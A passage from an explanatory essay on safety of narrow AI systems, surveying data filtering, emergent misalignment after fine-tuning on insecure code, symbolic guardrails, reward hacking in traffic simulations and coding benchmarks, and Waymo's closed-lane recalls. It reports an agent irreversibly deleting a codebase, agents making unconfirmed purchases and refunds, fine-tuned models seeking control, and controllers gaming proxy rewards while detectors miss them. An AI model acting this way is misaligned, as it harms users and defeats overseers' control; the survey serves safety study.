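Twenty times a small number can still be small, though. The 2.09 million tokens that undid the suppression are about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion that Glarou and Jaggi used to train their largest model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions didn't mean regaining all of its medical skill, and the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one on medical questions for as long as the researchers continued the training. Even so, undoing the suppression took very little training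 compared with the original amount.

Further training can also restore abilities that were filtered out of specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. When they scaled the models up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. The filtering was therefore quite selective, but further training on the removed data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing at most.

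Filtering training data removes facts more easily than it removes the ability to read and reason, so a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when given the relevant passage. Similarly, a traffic model with no training on employment law could still apply the rules on shift lengths if they appeared in a document it was processing.

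Simple pruning failed because skills share neurons, and two recent methods try to solve this problem. Developers can prevent this mixing by deciding beforehand where each kind of knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides a model's parameters into a part to keep and a part to discard. Training on text about the unwanted subject changes only the part to discard. On all other text, the model trains with that part switched off, so it learns to work without it. After training, the developers set the discarded parameters to zero.

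*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing models made up of many sub-networks, or "experts", and a router that chooses which experts handle each token. Further training writes the unwanted knowledge into a few designated experts, which developers can then remove. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods can produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

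All these techniques remove one subject from a general model. A language model without medicine still knows law, chemistry, programming and how to write a persuasive letter. Filtering is a good way to remove one known danger from a broad system, but it does not produce a system that does a single job. Making a narrow traffic model this way would mean removing almost everything, and the experiments offer little guidance on that.

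### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

Fine-tuning is the usual way to specialise a general model, but it can change the model's behaviour far outside the specialty. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers, who later published the work in *Nature*, named this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. They found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

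*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on nearly the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. The misbehaviour seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them. Quietly giving a customer dangerous code implies bad intent, while a teacher who provides the same code on request is helping.

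Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in models of different families and sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it appears even when fine-tuning makes only a very small and simple change to the network. The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. How often models misbehave depends strongly on which questions the researchers ask.

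One explanation is that general models have learned many characters, including malicious ones, from the text they were trained to predict. Fine-tuning on bad examples then strengthens an existing character, which is easier than learning a new habit that applies only to code. The "persona subspace" experiments tested this. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Ordinary fine-tuning led to broad misalignment in 27.7% of their tests. When they removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that had received no fine-tuning, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

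Removing the pattern and adding it both had the predicted effect, which is strong evidence that it contributes to the misbehaviour. This also suggests a remedy, but developers must apply it during fine-tuning, because editing the model's parameters afterwards left the misaligned tendency in place. When the researchers spread the same amount of bad data across more subjects, broad misalignment increased.

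Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that the starting model matters. Misalignment varied considerably between questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would behave on that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a suggestion in the literature that fits this result: broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, though the cause is still disputed.

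These experiments deliberately used bad examples, so they don't show that fine-tuning on good traffic data would corrupt a model. The practical worry is flawed data that looks harmless. A city might fine-tune a general model on ten years of maintenance reports, some written by contractors who hid faults to avoid penalties. The city would want the model to learn how to write reports, but the model might also learn to hide faults.

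If the explanation about existing characters is correct, this danger applies only to specialists that developers make from general models. A controller trained only on queue lengths has no malicious character to strengthen. This is a reason to train from scratch wherever that works, even if a fine-tuned general model would be cheaper or slightly better.

### Leaving the model general and limiting its job

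Restricting what a model may do avoids most of these difficulties, because developers don't have to find where its knowledge is stored. An AI agent acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call to send an e-mail, change a booking or delete a file. Its developers choose which tools to provide, and they can add a check that a call must pass before it runs.

In July 2025, an AI agent with no effective check on its actions irreversibly deleted a company's codebase, which its users had not expected it to do. Giving the agent a tool without a delete function would have prevented this, as would requiring a person's approval first.

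*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied such rules under the name *symbolic guardrails*. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code that inspects an action and blocks it if it breaks a stated rule. For example, before an airline's booking agent cancels a ticket, the program might check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. The alternatives are to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it, or to have another AI model watch for violations. Both make violations less likely but can't rule them out.

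A program can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it precisely. A review of 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of AI agents found that 85% stated no rules that anyone could check. Only five sets had checkable rules for an agent's behaviour in general, and all five were for agents with a limited job. This supports the claim that agents with bounded tasks are easier to make safe, since people can list what an airline's AI agent must never do but can hardly do so for an agent with access to a whole computer.

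The researchers then reviewed the rules for three such agents, which handled airline bookings, controls and navigation in a car, and medical records. Program code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and 95% of those needed only simple checks. The share varied from 17 of 18 rules for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for medical records. An AI model had written the medical rules, so they may not match what a hospital would want.

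Most of the remaining rules required judgement. Code can't easily decide whether an agent is keeping a neutral tone, inventing facts or offering compensation that the customer did not "explicitly" request. In traffic control, a program can likewise reject any command that gives pedestrians less than seven seconds to cross, but it can't reject every command that would be unfair to a neighbourhood.

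To test what guardrails do, the researchers ran each agent with and without them. The agent's instructions contained the full set of rules in both cases.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
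| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every row by design, because the count includes only rules that the guardrails enforce. More surprisingly, the agents became no less useful. The improvements for the car assistant and medical records over the same tools without guardrails are too large to be due to chance, though the airline agent's could easily be, since it had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a blocked action comes with an error message, so the agent can correct itself and try again when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong result.

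These models are old for late 2026, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 more than halved the airline agent's violations. But a company handling a million bookings would still have good reason to prefer a rule that always holds over a model that nearly always follows it.

The medical agent also broke fewer rules when it had narrower tools, even though the model and its knowledge stayed the same. With two general-purpose tools that could send almost any request to the records system, it broke a rule in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools instead, and still no guardrails, it broke one in 23%. Its success rate fell from 64% to 59% with the specific tools, then rose to 67% once the researchers added guardrails.

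Developers might hope to train an agent to be careful instead of relying on fixed rules. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested how well such training carries over to new tools. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect. Some tools only read information, some make changes that a person can correct later, and "destructive" ones do things that nobody can undo, such as deleting an event or sending an e-mail. The agent's instructions were to ask the user before any irreversible action.

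A small model with four billion parameters made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It also changed things unrelated to its assignment in 10% of the tasks. After fine-tuning on correct examples, it completed 99% of the tasks and made no destructive calls without confirmation.

The researchers then moved the model to an online shop with tools it had never used. Its success rate there rose from 74% before the training to 83% after it, but the model became less careful. Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Different versions of the trained model paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchases, and when the user complained about the wording of the answer, they paid again. Models from three other lines showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed actions rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

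The models had apparently learned to ask for confirmation before using particular office tools, without learning the principle behind it. The training had also made them more likely to act. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect into its description and varied the tools' names, but unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Another version, trained to recognise when none of its tools suited a request, made 64 unconfirmed calls.

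An agent's good behaviour in one job is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the next, even when the instructions are identical. A fixed rule in the program itself, such as blocking every destructive call until the user confirms, applies whether or not the agent has seen the tool before.

But such a rule needs accurate labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools in which such labels were widespread but too coarse to describe what a call would do. A city that connected a general agent to its traffic lights would have to write more precise labels itself. For example, it would have to decide whether switching off the signals at a junction counts as reversible, given that a driver may arrive before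 anyone turns them back on.

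## How does a system harm what its objective leaves out?

Suppose engineers score a signal controller only on collisions at its junctions:

r(t) = −(collisions during step t)

The best policy is then to keep every light red. In a simulator whose drivers always obey the signals, nobody enters a junction, so nobody crashes in one, and the controller gets the highest possible score of zero. Traffic stops across the whole city, but the score gives no credit for letting it move. A driverless car scored the same way would stay parked.

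Engineers would notice this on the first day and add waiting vehicles to the score. The new score still omits pedestrians, ambulances, noise and every street beyond the last sensor. Two timing plans that keep the same number of vehicles waiting get the same score, even if one makes pedestrians wait five minutes. If that plan also saves one car from stopping, it scores better.

A narrow goal leaves things out, so restricting an AI to one task does nothing to prevent harm to those things and may make it more likely. Restricting the actions available to the AI can, however, limit how far the harm goes.

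### Taking from whatever the score omits

A system harms what its objective leaves out when that thing competes for the same resources as the things the objective counts. For example, a traffic-light system might have 80 seconds of green to divide in each cycle, and engineers might start by giving 40 seconds to the main road, 20 to the side road and 20 to pedestrians. If the objective counts only vehicles, every second taken from pedestrians lets another car through, so training keeps moving seconds to the roads until pedestrians have only the minimum the hardware enforces, say, seven seconds.

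Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible value, b(k). If the system optimises until it settles in a final state s*, then

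s*(k) = b(k) for every attribute k that the objective omits.

If pedestrians had more than their minimum time, the controller could raise its score by moving a fraction of a second from them to the main road. A controller that has finished optimising therefore gives pedestrians no more than the minimum.

The result may be harmless, since seven seconds is enough to cross a narrow street. A second theorem covers harmful cases. For any level of overall well-being, however low, complete optimisation will end below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, this holds whenever gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another.

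For a narrow-task system, the worst possible outcomes for whatever the objective leaves out therefore matter as much as the objective itself. A controller that can only hold or change traffic lights cannot poison a river, and a minimum crossing time set in hardware protects pedestrians however the software is scored. But no hardware limits how long an ambulance can wait in traffic.

The model also shows why stronger optimisation can be worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes but put only two in the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system takes more from the two left out. A weaker optimiser that stopped early would have left people better off. The theorem assumes that nobody changes the objective. The paper shows that people can benefit in theory if they revise it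 at regular intervals.

### The car that never merges

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI systems on faulty proxy rewards, then measured how well they did on the true reward, which the training never used. They wanted to know when systems engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high proxy reward by doing something the designers did not want. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and an Atari game.

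The traffic simulator, Flow, extends a popular program, SUMO. Its simulated human drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The AI controls a few of the vehicles. It receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front and behind, and it chooses how hard each one accelerates or brakes. In one road layout, cars join a highway from a ramp. In the other, four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four AI-controlled cars among 10 to 20 human-driven ones.

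Pan and his co-authors sorted the faults into three kinds:

- A *weighting* error counts the right things but gives one of them the wrong importance. For example, too small a penalty on acceleration allows more carbon emissions.
- A *concept* error uses the wrong quantity to stand for an idea. Congestion could mean long journeys or low average speed, and these are not the same.
- A *scope* error measures too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

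In traffic, the true objective was to keep both journey times and acceleration low. Three of the four proxies failed:

| Proxy reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall in larger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | weighting | no |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | weighting | yes, suddenly |
| Average speed in place of journey time | concept | yes, suddenly |
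| Speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |

The researchers trained neural networks of many sizes on each proxy. The largest was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the setting. When the proxy was average speed, small networks drove the AI car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size left the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

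It may seem odd that both averages can rise together. Here is an invented example with 20 cars and a 3-kilometre stretch of road:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car held for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 20 cars at 25 m/s | 19 cars at 30 m/s, one at 0 |
| Mean speed | 25 m/s | (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5 m/s |
| Journey times | 20 cars at 120 s | 19 cars at 100 s, one at 3,600 s |
| Mean journey time | 120 s | (19 × 100 + 3,600) / 20 = 275 s |

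Nineteen drivers save 20 seconds each, or 380 seconds altogether, and the twentieth loses 3,480. Mean speed hides this loss because a stopped car counts as zero however long it waits. The stopped car can lower the mean by only 25/20 = 1.25 m/s, while every extra minute it spends on the ramp adds three seconds to the mean journey time. A short hold would be good policy here, since the mean journey time would also improve if the held car finished its journey within 500 seconds. But while the car is stopped, average speed gives the same score to a short hold and a permanent one, so training on it does not teach the system to end the hold.

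Pan and colleagues call the sudden change a *phase transition*, and they found one with four of the nine rewards. Such changes are a serious problem for anyone who supervises these systems. A city that replaced its controller with a slightly larger one every year might see small improvements and expect more, until one upgrade produced a completely different policy. The true reward also fell when the researchers let the AI cars control their acceleration more finely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

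They also tested whether software could detect a bad policy without knowing the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller model that people had checked. Each detector's score was how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would score 50%. On policies rewarded for average speed at the merge, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. No detector worked well in every case, and the one that did best at the merge scored only 57% on the scope error.

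This was a simulation, and its "larger" models were still tiny. The trusted model for the average-speed test had four internal neurons. Four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm. In the Atari game, for example, larger models that tried to survive without shooting also scored more points. So a faulty objective doesn't always cause harm, but designers can't easily tell beforehand which faults will.

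### Do more capable systems do this more?

Pan and his co-authors expected reward hacking to worsen as developers used more computing power. Later evidence, mostly from language models that write code, is mixed.

*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests to use while working and kept another set hidden. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, which narrowed the gap between the two scores, but even the strongest models did not close it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, found that in one environment reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, does not infer a general effect of size, because the models also differ in their training, prompts and tasks.

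The kind of training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models from DeepSeek. V3 exploited flaws in the scoring at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the idea that the danger comes from training hard against a flawed score.

Greater capability helps a system find flaws in its score, but it can also help the system work out what its designers meant. *SpecBench* attributes the better results of stronger models partly to the second effect. A coding model has seen so much of other people's code that it can often infer what a programmer wants from an incomplete request. A signal controller trained on queue lengths has no information about what the city wants except its score, so greater capability can only make it better at raising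 that score. A narrow system's lack of knowledge prevents it from planning against people, but also from noticing that its instructions are incomplete.

### Repairing a faulty score

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why average speed was a reasonable choice. Designers usually imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a score that works well for it, and in the paper's simulations of human-like driving, higher average speeds did go with shorter journeys. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving provides no evidence about what average speed measures when a car does. When Pan and colleagues' AI-controlled cars drove, higher average speeds tended to go with longer journeys. The relationship apparently depends on how the cars are driven, and training changes that.

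This suggests defining a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some *base policy*, such as human-like driving, gets into. Reward hacking then occurs if training on that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the system for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy. Training then maximises

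proxy reward − λ · √χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² measures how unfamiliar the new policy's situations are. To calculate χ², take each combination of situation and action, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, subtract one, and average the results over the new policy's behaviour. Suppose human-like cars spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the new policy's cars spend 10%. That ratio is 100, and χ² comes to about 9.8. It would be zero if the two policies behaved identically.

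Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the merging problem. Their true reward is negative, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Same, with a penalty on unfamiliar actions only | −1.29 |
| Same, with a penalty on unfamiliar situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

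Without a penalty, training made traffic about 25 times worse than human-like driving by this measure. Training with the best penalty achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. However, that penalty's strength was chosen because it worked best on the true reward, which real designers would not have to check against.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found another weakness: the repaired policy still visited some situations that never occurred under the base policy, where the mathematical guarantee does not apply. They traced this to too little training of a second neural network, which estimates the frequency ratios. Training it for longer reduced the problem. They then trained policies against the worst true reward that still had a chosen correlation with the proxy. In traffic, this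 improved the worst-case results while keeping the true reward competitive. Somebody still has to choose the correlation, and they write that there is no principled way to do so.

Unlike penalties on a system's overall impact, both methods need a base policy worth staying close to. If a city's existing signal policy is bad for pedestrians, a controller that stays close to it will probably be bad for them too.

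People can also correct the score directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with the faulty proxy and train a system on it. A judge then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy and chooses the better of each pair. From these choices, the method learns a correction to add to the proxy:

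new reward = proxy reward + correction

The method mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy rated too highly, and then the cycle repeats. The resulting policies did better than the reference policy in every setting, but in the traffic setting the method only matched the best competing method, which learned a reward from comparisons without using the proxy.

The judge in these experiments was a program that based its choices on the true reward over an entire run, with some random error. A human judge would have to see the harm to correct it. Someone who watched only the highway camera would probably prefer the runs in which the ramp car never moved, and their correction would then leave out the same harm as the original score.

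### Navigation apps and residential streets

Navigation apps have caused a similar problem on real roads. If thousands of drivers follow the routes an app displays, the app moves traffic about as effectively as a signal controller would. This applies even to Google Maps, which was Karnofsky's example of a safe tool because it displays a route and leaves the driving to a person.

Navigation apps typically minimise one driver's travel time. They ignore whether residential streets can absorb the extra cars, according to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019). *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that apps direct long-distance drivers onto roads unsuited to through traffic for time savings that are sometimes negligible. If the objective counts only the driver's travel time, saving ten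 seconds outweighs any amount of noise, road damage or danger outside a school. *Routes of Health*, a report by the City of Bellevue in Washington State, criticises apps for sending hurried drivers past schools and parks that planners had deliberately placed away from main roads.

Researchers have measured some of these effects. A Berkeley team led by Alexandre Bayen found that drivers who follow mapping apps spend many more minutes on low-capacity side streets (Route Fifty, *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, 2018). Another Berkeley study found that if 20% of drivers follow an app's advice during congestion, they can create new jams on both the main road and the alternative routes (AlgorithmWatch, *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*). In a practical experiment by Kojima and colleagues, some navigation systems encouraged drivers to cut through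 narrow streets, where pedestrians face a higher risk of an accident (cited in Lorente Martínez, *When Accidents Become Design Choices*).

Much of the other evidence consists of complaints, which can't show how much of the traffic the apps caused. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reported that residents of one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles blamed apps for a string of crashes. But the city's transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that it couldn't name any one reason for the increase in cut-through traffic, which existed long before the apps.

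Shortcuts can even slow down the drivers who take them. Lorente Martínez connects the apps to *Braess's paradox*, the discovery that adding a road to a congested network can make everyone's journey longer. An invented town shows how. Each morning 1,000 drivers cross it by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow bridge, which takes n/50 minutes when n cars use it, and a wide bypass that always takes 25 minutes. One route has its bridge first and the other has its bridge last. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes

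500/50 + 25 = 35 minutes.

An app then finds a residential street that connects the two bridges in one minute. The first driver to use both bridges takes about 21 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone does it, each journey takes

1,000/50 + 1 + 1,000/50 = 41 minutes.

No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because going back to a bypass would take 20 + 25 = 45 minutes. The app gave each driver the fastest route available at the time. Every journey now takes six minutes longer than before, and all 1,000 cars pass through a street that used to be quiet.

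An app could minimise total delay for all drivers instead, but Lorente Martínez points out that drivers would switch to a competitor that gave them faster routes. Google has nevertheless tried something similar. Its researchers used Google Maps to reroute a small share of drivers in ten American cities and spread traffic more evenly, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Koumpouras (2026), in *Google*, gives the share as 2% and reports that congestion fell for everyone. This approach takes other drivers into account, but a measure of congestion still leaves out people who live beside the road.

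In the Swiss canton of Uri, residents have organised against detour traffic. The main motorway between northern and southern Switzerland passes through a narrow valley there before it enters the Gotthard tunnel. The Swiss government report *Ausweichverkehr entlang der Nord-Süd-Achsen im Alpenraum* (Bundesrat, 2024) says that southbound traffic backs up at the tunnel on more than 100 days a year. Drivers who leave the motorway fill the only parallel road, which runs through the villages. The report says residents face slower local journeys and buses, more accidents, noise and exhaust fumes, and longer waits for emergency services. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) describes how navigation systems direct drivers onto this road, and mentions a petition for protection with more than 3,000 signatures.

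It would be hard to include the villagers' health in an app's objective. Zeiter and colleagues distinguish the fumes that leave an exhaust pipe from the fumes people breathe, because the air spreads and dilutes them on the way, and concentrations vary strongly over short distances. An engineer who added pollution to the objective would need to know where people breathe it as well as how much the cars emit.

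The authorities have mostly changed the roads rather than the apps' objectives. They close motorway entrances near the tunnel during jams, so drivers gain less by leaving and rejoining further on. Kanton Uri's *Staumanagement Uri* (2024), a leaflet for residents, reports that the measures introduced in 2023 worked on all but a few days. GLP Uri's *Ausweichverkehr* (2025), a statement by a local party, reports that in May 2025 one chamber of the Swiss parliament accepted proposals to let cantons temporarily reserve village roads for residents and local access, and to require navigation devices to show the closures. An app that respected the closures could still minimise each driver's travel time, but not by sending through-traffic past villagers' homes.

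## What happens when the situation falls outside what the system was built for?

A traffic signal controller can have a good objective for ordinary weekdays and still do badly on the night of an evacuation. Makers of driving systems guard against this kind of failure by stating an operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for. They usually describe it in the terms of J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The conditions can include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day, and whether certain road or traffic features are present. For example, a maker might state that its system works only on freeways, in daylight and fair weather, and away from roadworks.

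J3016 also grades systems by whether a person or the system must act when those conditions end. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping or parking. A Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions and could drive wherever a competent person could.

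A Level 4 car therefore has to notice that it is leaving its conditions, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Condition | How a car can check it |
|---|---|
| Inside the approved area | compare its position with a map |
| Daylight | read a clock or a light sensor |
| No heavy rain or fog | use its sensors and weather reports |
| No roadworks | recognise cones, signs and workers, or get notice from the road authority |
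| Nobody directing traffic by hand | recognise a person, the person's authority and the gesture |

Writing "no roadworks" on the list keeps a car out of roadworks only if the car can recognise them.

A car can also get into trouble without leaving its stated conditions. For example, a robotaxi approved for a freeway in clear weather may come upon a load of mattresses in the road, which nobody prepared it to handle. If a robotaxi approved only for dry weather meets snow, however, it has left its operational design domain, and it should detect this and stop. Engineers need a better monitor to detect when the car has left its domain, but to deal with hazards like the mattresses they have to improve the driving or remove some roads from the approved list.

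### When an unfamiliar situation looks familiar

Engineers can also try to detect unfamiliar situations without listing them. One method is to train several neural networks on the same data and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning, since the outputs tend to match on inputs that were common in that data. Another is to measure how far the current sensor readings are from anything in the training data.

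Both methods work best when the scene looks strange. A freeway lane that a road crew has closed for the night may look entirely normal, with smooth asphalt, clear markings and no obstacles. The cones marking the closure are also common in training data. Only their meaning for that lane is unusual, and a detector that compares appearances can easily miss it.

A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles and, once every 10,000 miles, comes to a closed lane that a car could enter by mistake. That happens 100 times, and a detector that catches 95% of these cases still lets five cars in. If it also raises one false alarm every 1,000 miles, it produces 1,000 of them, so only about 9% of its 1,095 alarms are real. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then more cars enter closed lanes. They can't simply accept the false alarms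 either, because a car that brakes for no reason on a freeway endangers the traffic behind it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). The following spring, its cars began driving into roadworks. Waymo described the problem in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one entry into roadworks on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

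Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it looked for the causes, then recalled 3,871 vehicles. In such a recall, a company formally admits a safety defect, which it can usually fix with a software update. According to the filing, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

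The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November the company updated its software again, this time to reduce how often cars came near closed lanes. Three more cars then entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers dates these entries to 9 November.

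By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was concerned about two incidents. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, the date given in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). If that date is right, they were probably among the eight earlier entries, not the three on 9 November. The day after the Route 101 incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to hold it back.

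The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public on 17 November. In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after corrective measures following the May incidents. The ban has no end date. Potter reports that before the ban can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

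Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which California's order did not cover. The company said this was to evaluate its performance, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It still carried passengers on ordinary streets and tested on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also cover the sixth, so 4,488 is much more likely to be correct.

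Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The article mentions no injuries. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

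Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, and it pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. That record is real, but it is weak evidence about closed lanes because Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance that eleven entries would produce none. Road workers rely on closed lanes being empty, so the first collision could be very serious.

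### What a row of cones means

Cones on a fast road usually stand far enough apart for a car to drive between them. They close a lane because a crew has put them out to signal a road authority's decision, and drivers generally comply. A person who knows this can infer that there may be workers around the next bend. A driving system that models only lanes, obstacles and moving vehicles may rate the empty lane as safer than the crowded one beside it.

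Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, makes a similar point about a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, for example while a crew clears debris ahead. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California and found it confusing the first time. He slowed down anyway, because he knew enough about the police to work out that an officer weaving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. Hogan describes driving as a social behaviour, in which people wave each other through and improvise some order when the traffic lights fail.

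The collision at the hand-directed intersection involved a different kind of knowledge, namely that an officer's instruction still applies when a van blocks the driver's view of the officer. A system that responds only to what it can currently see may lose the instruction when it loses sight of the officer and then treat the scene as an ordinary junction, even if it correctly recognised the officer a moment earlier.

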